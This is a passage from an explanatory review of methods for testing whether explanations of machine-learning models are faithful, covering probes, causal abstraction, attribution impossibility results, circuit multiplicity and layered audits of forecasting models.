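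The result can depend on how researchers compare the maps. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised much of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map produced by a method called integrated gradients. The maps also remained similar by a measure that ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. When the measure included that distinction, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

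Whether a method passes can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed: it highlighted the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those for a random network. It may have failed the original test because most ordinary photographs have a single main object, which both trained and random networks tend to outline. Failing that test is therefore a good reason to distrust a method on similar images, but it does not show that the method is useless on all images.

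Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A program that used a network's weights to generate random noise would produce a new map whenever the weights changed, so it would pass without explaining anything about the network.

### What a probe needs for comparison

Some explanations are about what a network represents internally, such as a taxi's position or the squares of an Othello board. Researchers often test these with an ordinary probe, which, unlike the inductive bias probe, does not require training the network further. But a probe can succeed because it has learned the task on its own, or because the information was already obvious in the input.

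John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed the first of these problems in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). To check a probe that reads parts of speech, for example, they assign each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The network has no reason to represent random labels, so any success comes from the probe's ability to memorise. They then calculate

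selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only five points. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internal workings, low selectivity means that researchers cannot tell whether the probe found real structure.

The control task has to be a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in Hewitt and Liang's control the word always has the same label. A probe can therefore do well on the control by memorising each word's label, which is not enough for the real task.

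In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (October 2026), Mavani, Atri and Ji tested Toto, a model that forecasts measurements from computer systems, such as response times and disk use. They trained probes to read four facts about each set of measurements from Toto's activations, and added comparisons with the raw input and with an untrained network. The table gives average F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

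| Fact | Probe on Toto | Probe on Toto with random weights | Best model trained on the raw input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short or medium time between measurements | 0.766 | 0.547 | 0.633 |
| Type of measurement | 0.545 | 0.398 | 0.498 |
| Kind of computer system | 0.484 | 0.362 | 0.482 |
| Number of measurements recorded together | 0.471 | 0.250 | 0.961 |

The probe on Toto predicted the time between measurements and the type of measurement better than every comparison did. For the kind of system, a model given the raw input did just as well as the probe. Without that comparison, the probe's score would have looked like evidence that Toto had learned something special, since a probe trained on shuffled labels scored only 0.317. The raw-input models trained on only 500 series, so a better one might also match the probe on the first two properties.

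### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Mavani and colleagues then tested whether changing what a probe reads would change Toto's forecast. They chose "future burstiness", a measure of how far the next values will jump from their usual level. For 40 calm series in each of five random splits of the data, they replaced some or all of Toto's activations with activations from a bursty series. For comparison, they also made the replacement with activations from a randomly chosen series.

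The bursty series raised the probe's reading more than the random one for about two-thirds of the targets. But it produced a burstier forecast for only 48% of them when the researchers replaced a quarter of the activations, 43% when they replaced half, and 39% when they replaced all. A similar experiment on another model, MOMENT, used more closely matched series for comparison and also changed the probe's reading as intended without consistently improving the forecast.

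This experiment shows that a probe's reading can change without the expected change in the forecast, but it does not prove that Toto's forecasts don't depend on burstiness. The probe explained only about 11% of the variation in future burstiness, no more than a probe given six simple statistics of the input. The bursty and random series may also have differed in other ways. The researchers did not run the experiment on the time between measurements or the type of measurement, the two facts that the probe read best relative to the comparisons, so it is unknown whether Toto uses either of them in its forecasts.

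### A worked example of causal abstraction

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give a simple example of information that a network holds but never uses. The network adds three numbers, x, y and z. It calculates the internal values A = x + y, B = x + y + z and C = z, and outputs B. A probe can read x + y perfectly from A, although A has no effect on the output.

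Now compare it with a network that outputs A + C. Both networks always give the right answer, and a probe finds x + y at A in both. Someone might explain either of them by saying that it adds x and y first and then adds z. To test this explanation, a researcher can swap a value from one calculation into another:

1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6, and record the value at A, which is 9.
2. Run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the value at A with 9.
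3. Compare the output with what the explanation predicts, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

| Network | Output for 1, 2, 3 | Output after the swap | Prediction of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs A + C | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Outputs B | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. If every swap gives the predicted output, including swaps of the part that holds z, the simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means each step of the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the step has the same effect as changing that part. The network can have many internal details that the algorithm leaves out.

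Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps with the predicted output / all swaps tested

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes this as a graded measure of faithfulness and notes that researchers have extended the method to large language models. But some swaps are too easy to pass. For example, swapping in the value of A from 2, 1 and 6 changes nothing, because 2 + 1 equals 1 + 2. If x, y and z can be any digits from 0 to 9, the network that ignores A still gives the predicted output for 6.7% of all swaps. Geiger and colleagues therefore pay special attention to swaps that should change the answer.

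Researchers tested the method on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They generated the sentences with known logical rules, so they knew which intermediate steps a correct algorithm would take. A network based on BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right, and an LSTM got 46%. For most of the steps, they found a sizeable set of examples on which the BERT network behaved as the algorithm predicted. The sets were much smaller for the LSTM. In this case, the more accurate network also had more of the correct structure.

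Probes gave a much less specific result than swaps. When Geiger and colleagues looked for the logical relation between two noun phrases in BERT, probes could read it at nearly every location they tried, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

### When an explanation is only partly right

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) tests the addition example on a real language model. The researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes, then tested several explanations at each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, the network kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 it held only their total. In between, the explanation that it had added x and y but not z was only partly right, though it was more accurate than the same claim about any other pair.

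High accuracy is informative only if the explanation could easily have been wrong. The explanation that the network holds the total of all three numbers was perfectly accurate at every layer. But the swaps covered enough of the activations to carry everything that affected the answer, so this accuracy shows little more than that the network gets the sum right.

Pîslar and colleagues deal with partly correct explanations by using different algorithms for different inputs. They report how many inputs the algorithms explain and how accurately. An analyst can then choose between a fairly accurate explanation of many inputs and a very accurate explanation of fewer, much as Jacovi and Goldberg recommended.

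In a large network, a value such as x + y is often spread across many neurons, so researchers may have to transform the activations before a swap and reverse the transformation afterwards. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) includes this procedure in its general theory. The transformation must not be too flexible, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without restrictions almost any network can match any algorithm.

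### Interventions in a weather model

Nobody has a complete algorithm to compare with a weather model, but researchers can change parts of the model and check whether the forecast responds as it should if an explanation is correct. Gu and Last did this with GraphCast, Google DeepMind's forecasting model, in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (November 2026). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many "features", only a few of which are active at once.

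GraphCast does its calculations on a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe. Gu and Last rotated the weather in the input, for example by 90 degrees of longitude, and checked whether each feature moved with it. Six features stayed at the same mesh points, so they had no obvious physical meaning. Removing one of them increased the error by 1.50 m, or 19%, in a standard two-day forecast of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa. Removing a different feature that covered a similar area had almost no effect.

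An explanation of GraphCast that mentioned only winds, moisture and storms might satisfy a meteorologist, but it would leave out the mesh-bound features that the forecasts also depend on. This dependence is not necessarily a fault, since a model that calculates on a mesh may need some way to keep track of the mesh. Gu and Last suggest that these features might help carry information between regions, but an early test of this idea found almost no effect. Many of the effects of removing mesh-bound features were also smaller than 19%.

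They then studied a known weakness. GraphCast underestimates how far the pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone falls when the storm intensifies quickly. Gu and Last selected one feature associated with convection, the rise of warm, moist air, and another associated with vorticity, or spin, near the surface. They changed each feature's activation f near the storm by the formula

f′ = f + (α − 1) · max(f − f_normal, 0)

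where f_normal is its usual level at that place and time of year without a storm. Setting α to 0 removes the excess activation, and setting it to 2 doubles the excess.

Across seven cyclones, removing the excess reduced the predicted fall in pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the vorticity feature. This supports the explanation that GraphCast uses these features to predict how storms intensify. For comparison, Gu and Last tested features that are active about equally often worldwide and found a median effect of less than 0.1 hPa. But inside the storms, the comparison features were only about 2% as active as the group of convection features, so the intervention had little to remove. The effect may therefore be less specific to the convection and vorticity features than the comparison suggests.

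Amplifying the features brought many forecasts closer to the target. The unmodified forecasts had a median pressure error of 6.4 hPa. The table shows the median error after each correction, depending on how the researchers chose α.

| Correction | Best α for each storm, chosen in hindsight | Correction chosen using only the other six storms |
|---|---|---|
| Amplify the convection feature | 2.4 hPa | 7.4 hPa |
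| Amplify the vorticity feature | 2.5 hPa | 2.5 hPa |
| Add the average error of the other storms | not applicable | 2.3 hPa |

Amplifying the convection feature cut the error by a median of 51% when the amplification factor, α, was set to the best value for each storm. But a forecaster cannot know that value in advance, and choosing it afterwards means tuning on the test data. When Gu and Last used the other storms to choose α, the median gain disappeared. For Typhoon Haiyan, an α of 1.25 reduced the error from 1.8 to 1.2 hPa, while an α of 2.5 raised it to 7.5 hPa. In a further test on five storms in the southern hemisphere, amplifying three convection features at a fixed α of 2 reduced the error in four cases and increased it in one.

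The vorticity feature worked much better, since the same setting improved the forecasts for all seven storms. Adding the average error of the other storms to each forecast did slightly better still, and requires no knowledge of GraphCast's internal workings. This result does not count against the explanation, because a statistical correction can fix an error without identifying its cause.

The names of the features are less certain than their effects. Gu and Last labelled them by the weather conditions in which they tend to be active, so the "convection" feature may partly represent something else that happens in the same places. They also measured errors against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that GraphCast was trained to match. For these seven storms, the lowest pressures in ERA5 are more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements, so a forecast that matched ERA5 perfectly would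 still badly underestimate the storms' strength.

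## How far can tests of structure be trusted?

An explanation can pass a removal test or a series of interchange interventions and still mislead someone who relies on it. The test may not measure what that person wanted to know, or several conflicting explanations may pass it. Even a perfect description of a model may be wrong about the world.

### Is interpretability a clear enough goal?

Developers often call a model interpretable without explaining what they mean. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton) separates several meanings: that a person can work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each input, weight and step has a plain meaning, or that the training method can be proved to settle on a single solution. A linear formula with 1,000 clearly labelled inputs has plain parts and a well-understood training method. But at ten seconds per multiplication,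 a loan officer would need nearly three hours to work through one application, so a small neural network could be easier to check.

Parts of a model that seem to have a plain meaning can also mislead. In a formula for flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say what they mean by it. If they offer a post-hoc explanation, they should also state its purpose and show that it serves that purpose.

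Krishnan (2020) goes further in *Against Interpretability*, arguing that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property captures it. She also thinks people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination, and can often pursue that goal directly. Even a full causal account of a network may not justify its output. According to a summary by Pedeferri (2021), Krishnan compares receiving such an account to asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired.

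The charge of vagueness is weaker against tests that define what they measure, such as interchange intervention accuracy. Krishnan's advice to pursue goals directly worked well for the hospital algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for illness. Researchers exposed the fault without reading the formula, but they knew which outcome to compare with the scores. In the pneumonia data, researchers learned how the hospitals had coded normal heart rates only because they saw a strangely flat curve. If a rejected applicant has a right to reasons, an explanation is part of the goal, so another kind of test can't replace it.

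### What an attribution leaves out

Attributions, for example, explain something different from what users tend to want to know. An applicant who sees that her number of credit cards added 0.2 to her score may conclude that another card would raise it further. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than a guess.

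Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is "complete" if its credits always add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over some background data:

sum of credits = f(x) − average of f over the background data

A method is "linear" if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, the method gives each input the credit it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

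Suppose a credit score depends only on how many cards a person has, and the background data contain five people, who have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 cards.

| Number of cards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Score from model B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

For someone with three cards, any complete method gives a credit of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 under both models. A fourth card would raise her score under model A and lower it under model B. The credit correctly describes how her score compares with the average, but it doesn't show how her score would change if she had more or fewer cards.

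The general theorem concerns a user who must decide from the credits alone which of two behaviours a model has near a particular case. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when it is absent. Taking the worst case over all the models in the class,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

which is what a coin flip achieves. The theorem assumes that the background data include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition. Linear models do not, and for them these methods give the right answer.

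Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since a worst-case result might matter little if real networks rarely behaved that way. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the credits to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

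They recommend deciding exactly what to find out about the model and then querying it directly. In the example, someone can enter four cards and read the new score. This takes many more queries when several inputs might act together. Suppose the output can change no faster than the inputs, and a tester wants at least a 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in output when inputs move by up to 5%. Their formula gives five random queries for one input and roughly 20,000 for ten.

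Retraining creates another difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it puts every pair of inputs in order). In the drug example, a faithful ranking puts the dose first for the predictor 2·x1 and the chart first for 2·x2. If retraining can produce either predictor, the ranking must change when the predictor does, misdescribe one of them, or leave the two inputs tied. A tie is the most useful of these to a doctor who wants to know about the drug, because it shows that the data can't separate the two inputs.

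### Finding faults that nobody suspects

Direct questions work only if someone knows what to ask, so explanations would be especially valuable if they revealed unexpected faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether they do by planting faults in networks that classified X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one category. They counted a network as faulty if adding the same signal to other images made it classify them in that category more than 85% of the time.

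Heat maps usually highlighted a tag when users already knew about it and examined images that contained it. Blur was much harder to detect. Heat maps also tended to highlight tags for networks that did not rely on them, so a user who suspected a tag could wrongly conclude that the network relied on it.

Two hundred people then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were warned about possible false signals. The table gives the median ratings for faulty models.

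| Explanation shown | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but the only group that clearly rejected the faulty model had received a warning and saw scores for named concepts. Someone has to choose those concepts in advance, so they help little with a fault that nobody has thought of.

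Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations may contain the evidence even if people can't see it. On simple images of shapes, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks for each planted signal. They then trained a classifier to judge from a network's explanations whether it was faulty. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80% to 89% with influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing.

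This is a good reason to develop automatic tools for reading explanations. It does not show that such a tool would find an unknown fault, because the classifier learned from many networks with the same planted signal, and a hospital that had such a collection would already know which fault to look for.

### Many explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a great many incompatible explanations of a network's internal workings can pass the same test, even when researchers intervene on the network itself to check them. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether only the left input is 1 or only the right one.

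The researchers searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that produce the right outputs on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits, which had an average of 536 possible interpretations each as a set of logical steps, for a total of 45,543. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for where in the network each might be running. Both fitted with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, in 159 ways altogether.

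Larger networks had more explanations. Networks with five neurons in each hidden layer had a median of 910,000 circuit interpretations. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

Some of this ambiguity comes from weak tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two internal values, A and B, each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either is 1. An explanation that includes only A predicts every normal output correctly, and so does one that includes only B. Changing A and B separately settles the matter:

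| | Output for an input of 1 | After setting A to 0 | After setting B to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation with only A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation with only B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The simplest explanations are wrong here, because they omit the backup that keeps the network working when one part fails.

Different circuits may also be different descriptions of the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models' task was to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text. Circuits found with rare words had different connections from those found with common words, yet each worked about as well on the other kind of word. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most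 of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. The same procedure can detect a difference, as it did in small networks that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules.

This is reassuring, but only about one simple task. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. It argues that evidence of this kind is too unstable to support a statement to a regulator. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a way to guarantee that circuits stay stable when the example inputs change slightly. A stable circuit would be easier for a second auditor to reproduce, but it could still be wrong if the method makes the same mistake every time.

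*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how easily a demonstration can suggest too much. Yavuz asked three small language models questions with an intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" He replaced the activity of 12 selected neurons with their activity when the model was asked only for the country. For 28 of 32 questions, the model then preferred the intermediate answer (France, in this example) to the final one (Paris). Changing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

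Changing the model's preference through these 12 neurons does not show that they find the capital. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that a few neurons were often enough to change the preference. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. In a separate experiment, switching off 12 neurons reduced a model's preference for the right capital by 27%, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the same 12 neurons their values from other questions changed almost nothing. They were supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any question, and there was no evidence that they stored anything about the particular city. An auditor who compared them only with random neurons would have missed this.

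The right level of detail is also uncertain. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components were similar even for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons varied between examples of the same task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a network must have several valid interpretations, because people can describe it at different levels. A coarse description and a detailed one can both be right unless they predict different results for the same intervention, so auditors should look for such an intervention.

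Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation is useful for predicting or controlling a network. An engineer who wants to change an answer can use any group of neurons that changes it. But if she wants instead to prevent a behaviour, missing the backup in the network with A and B would be a serious mistake.

### Do learned features beat random ones?

The sparse autoencoders that researchers use to find features, as in the study of GraphCast, raise a similar problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations by mixing 3,200 known features, about 20 at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. They found the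 common features but missed nearly all the rare ones.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that could not fully learn. In the version that did best, each feature started in a random direction and had to stay close to it.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Version kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of descriptions of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
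| Finding a given concept in single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance.

The comparison is less damaging because features kept "close" can still learn: the limit allows up to 36% of a feature's squared length to point in a new direction. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell to around 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests and do not reject the method. Their results don't invalidate the measured effects of changing GraphCast's features, but they are a reason to doubt that a feature with a convincing name is a natural unit of the model.

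### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin argue that even if better methods solved all these problems, a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model could still be wrong about how the world works. Their reason is that neither the accuracy score nor the faithfulness score takes the structure of the world as an input.

The X-ray networks relied on side markers, and the heat maps showed these markers in the same way as lung tissue. Researchers needed to know about medicine and the source of the images to tell which was irrelevant. In the earlier case of posture, no amount of extra data from patients exposes the problem.

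In the third case, no feature is misleading and the model agrees with the world on every input, but it reaches its answers by different steps. Suppose water flows from three tanks at rates x, y and z. The pipes from the first two tanks join, and the third pipe joins them further on. A model predicts the total flow perfectly by adding y and z and then adding x. A faithful explanation describes those steps, but an engineer who mistook it for a plan of the pipes would be wrong about which two join first. With flows of 4, 5 and 6, she would expect closing the first shared pipe to leave a flow of 4, but it would leave 6.

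Another engineer might happen to have a model that adds x and y first. Her belief about the pipes would be true, but her evidence would be no better than her colleague's, since both models have perfect scores. Oh and Jin conclude that those scores cannot justify her belief.

The example works only if nobody closes the shared pipe during testing. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that accuracy under enough interventions reveals causal structure, at least in the settings it covers. Oh and Jin can accept this, because they count experiments on the real system among the outside sources that can supply the missing evidence. Their argument is therefore strongest against people who treat an ordinary accuracy score plus an explanation as a discovery about causes.

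### Can causal assumptions fill the gap?

A modeller could instead build causal knowledge into the model. If the engineers know which pipes join first, they can allow only models that add x and y before z. A faithful explanation will then show the correct order in which the pipes join. Oh and Jin reply that the modeller supplied this structure, so neither the accuracy score nor the explanation discovered it. The model can still differ from the world in finer detail than the modeller specified. It might look up x + y in a stored table, which does not resemble water meeting in a pipe.

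They are right that the assumption needs its own support, but a model built on it can still teach us something new. In the earlier example of a drug that helps only resistant patients, the analyst could work out the effect of treating everyone only by combining the records with knowledge of how doctors chose whom to treat. If the analyst had been mistaken about how doctors chose, the answer could have been wrong even if the model was accurate and its explanation faithful.

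Experiments outside the model are more direct. If a faithful explanation shows that a network relies on a certain gene to predict patients' response to a drug, a biologist can switch off that gene in living cells and see whether their response to the drug changes. A change would be evidence about the gene's role in those cells. The explanation helps by suggesting which of thousands of genes to test.

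Philosophers distinguish a "how-possibly" explanation, which describes a way something could happen, from a "how-actually" explanation, which describes how it does happen. Before the experiment, the biologist has at most a how-possibly explanation. Oh and Jin think even this needs some outside support. The X-ray networks relied on side markers too, but no doctor would investigate whether a marker causes disease. Oh and Jin draw on the philosopher Sullivan, who argues that an opaque model can still help us understand the world. She thinks the main problem is "link uncertainty", a lack of outside evidence connecting the features a model relies on with what it predicts.

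How much this gap matters depends on what the explanation is for. A rejected loan applicant wants to know how the bank's model treated her, and a faithful explanation can tell her that even if the model is wrong about why people default. The bank should say which changes it used to test the explanation and whether other explanations also passed. If it wants to reduce defaults by changing something the model relies on, it needs separate evidence that the change will work, such as a trial with some borrowers.

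## How do audits test accuracy and structure separately, and what have they found?

A layered audit separately tests and reports how well a model predicts, whether an explanation describes the model, and whether changing one of the model's inputs would change the real-world outcome. In the second half of 2026, researchers published such audits of models that forecast sales, tutor pupils and advise on school courses.

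### One question per layer

Each layer of an audit has its own question, evidence and rule for passing. The auditor writes down these rules before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to move a threshold until the model passes. The auditor also builds models with known faults and runs every check on them, because a pass means little if the check has never caught a fault.

The auditor reports a separate score for each layer because an average can hide how a model fails. In the drug example, the predictor 2·x2 is perfectly accurate but depends entirely on the wrong input, so it scores 100% for accuracy and 0% for structure, an average of 50%. A model that scored 50% on both would have the same average, but a hospital would have to fix the two models in different ways.

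Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, apply this approach to "grounding", the connection between a word a system uses and what the word refers to. They trained a small agent to move around a plane in response to commands combining a coloured landmark with a direction, such as "red west". Its interpretation of each of the six words was within 0.1 units of the correct one. It also got close enough to the target, within 0.5 units, on seven of the eight two-word commands.

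The agent succeeded on 87.5% of commands overall, but on only one of the two that had not appeared in training. It failed on "red west", missing by 0.58 units. Adding its own interpretations of "red" and "west" would have brought it within 0.5 units, so the fault lies in how it combined the words, not in what it had learned about either one. Quigley and Maynard had set a threshold in advance for only one measurement, the effect of switching off the part of the network that takes in the second word, so they present the other figures as descriptions of the agent, without a pass or fail.

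### A baseline for the accuracy layer

An accuracy score needs a suitable baseline. R² compares a model with one that always predicts the average, which is a weak baseline if the outcome changes slowly. For example, a persistence forecast, which predicts that tomorrow's temperature will equal today's, is usually much more accurate than predicting the yearly average, and it requires no knowledge of meteorology.

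*Prediction or Persistence?* (Maheshwari, November 2026) proposed reporting a persistence baseline next to every future-prediction score for video world models, which robot developers use to anticipate what a camera will see. These models have an encoder, which turns video into an internal representation, and a predictor, which estimates the representation of what comes next. In each of 27,000 trials, a model received a clip of someone doing a household task and had to pick the true continuation from 11 clips of the same video. Random guessing would be right 9.1% of the time. For the baseline, Maheshwari left out the predictor, so the model picked the clip most like the one it had just received.

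| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy without the predictor | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 73.6% | 44.4% | +29 |
| V-JEPA 2, larger version | 43.7% | 39.6% | +4 |
| V-JEPA 2, smaller version | 42.4% | 39.6% | +3 |
| LeWM | 20.1% | 20.8% | −1 |
| DINO-WM | 13.6% | 31.5% | −18 |

The V-JEPA 2 models are right more than four times as often as guessing, but their predictors contribute very little. For one-second continuations, the smaller model was right 45.2% of the time with its predictor and 50.0% without it. The predictor did help with four-second continuations, raising accuracy from 25.8% to 36.1%.

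Some of these differences are less reliable than others. The larger V-JEPA 2 shares a baseline with the smaller one, so some of its four-point difference may come from a better encoder. LeWM and DINO-WM predict the results of a robot's actions, and the household videos contain no such actions, so their negative differences do not show that the predictors fail in normal use. A positive difference shows that the predictor adds something, but a predictor that relied on a shortcut could also beat persistence.

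### An audit of sales forecasts

The most detailed layered audit is *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting* (Iyer, November 2026), a single-author preprint. Iyer audited a sales-forecasting model from an earlier paper that Iyer co-wrote. The paper calls it a world model because it keeps an internal state for each product in each shop and updates it step by step according to planned prices and promotions. Iyer also audited LightGBM, a widely used program that combines many decision trees.

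Both models can explain a forecast by making it twice, once with the shop's plan and once with the regular price and no promotions:

lift = forecast with the plan − forecast with nothing planned

If the model forecasts sales of 140 units with the promotion and 100 without it, the explanation is a baseline of 100 plus a lift of 40. Switching off only one part of the plan gives that part's contribution to the forecast. The explanation is faithful to the model almost by definition, because it consists of the model's outputs under two plans. The actual lift depends on shoppers and may not be 40 units.

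Iyer defined eight checks and set pass rules for six of them before seeing any audit results. Several of the checks use a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put items in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Check | What it tests | Rule for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Baseline and lift add up to the forecast, and the lift is zero when nothing is planned | Discrepancies below 0.1% of the largest forecast |
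| Randomisation | The lifts change when random weights replace the learned ones | Rank correlation with the original lifts below 0.5 |
| Stability | Copies trained with different random seeds give similar lifts | Average rank correlation of at least 0.7 |
| Price direction | A deeper price cut does not lower the forecast | Fewer than 1% of steps fail |
| Agreement with sales | Forecasts and lifts match sales in weeks with something planned | Total forecast 0.8 to 1.25 times sales, rank correlation of at least 0.3 |
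| Agreement with LightGBM | A second model gives similar lifts | Rank correlation of at least 0.5 |
| Measured cause | The model's response to a price change matches the response estimated from real price changes | None fixed in advance |
| Plan read-back | A probe can read the plan from the model's internal state | None |

Only the measured-cause check compares the model with an estimate of what a change does. The other checks compare the model's explanation with the model itself, common sense, past sales or another model trained on the same sales.

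### Generated shops with known effects

Iyer simulated 260 weeks of sales for 20 products in 18 shops to find out what each check can detect. A promotion raised expected sales by 40% and a display raised them by 25%. Iyer set the price elasticity, the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price, to −2.5 for a temporary price cut and −0.5 for a lasting change in the regular price. Demand also varied with factors missing from the models' data.

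Iyer then planted faults by shuffling parts of the training data. Models trained on shuffled prices could not learn how price affects sales. Their explanations attributed no effect to price and about twice the true effect to promotions. The price-direction check caught every model with this fault, while checking agreement with sales caught none. But the price-direction check also failed the sound LightGBM models, because decision trees respond to price in steps and a deeper price cut sometimes lowered their forecasts. Failing this check is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but not enough to reject it.

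Shuffling the promotions and displays produced a fault that was harder to catch. When merchants made their plans at random, the model gave promotions 0.14 times their true effect, displays 0.05 times and price 1.35 times. It still passed the checks of construction, price direction, and agreement with sales and LightGBM, because its total lift was roughly right. Comparing it with LightGBM separately for each part of the plan revealed the fault. The rank correlation for promotions was 0.29, compared with 0.80 for a sound world model. Iyer added this comparison after seeing the first results, so it needs a new test with a threshold set in advance.

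### When merchants promote in busy weeks

In one version of the generated data, merchants planned promotions at random. In the other, they were more likely to promote in weeks when demand was already high, as real merchants often do. The world model forecast better in the second version, with a scaled error of 0.345 compared with 0.401, because a planned promotion was a sign of high demand. But its estimates of the lift from promotions were 1.33 to 1.40 times the true values.

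A model can forecast sales correctly and still be wrong about the lift, the sales that a promotion adds. Suppose a product sells 100 units in an ordinary week, and a merchant promotes it in a week when it would have sold 115 anyway. The promotion adds 40%, or 46 units, for total sales of 161. A model that predicts 161 units in promoted weeks and 100 in other weeks forecasts both correctly, but it puts the lift at 61 units, 1.33 times the true figure. Hospital records can mislead in the same way when doctors give a drug mainly to the patients it helps.

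All three trained copies of the world model passed the checks of construction, stability, price direction, agreement with sales and agreement with LightGBM. Comparison with past sales cannot reveal the error, because the extra units did sell. Comparison with LightGBM cannot reveal it either, because LightGBM was trained on the same sales and overstated the lift by a factor of 1.26.

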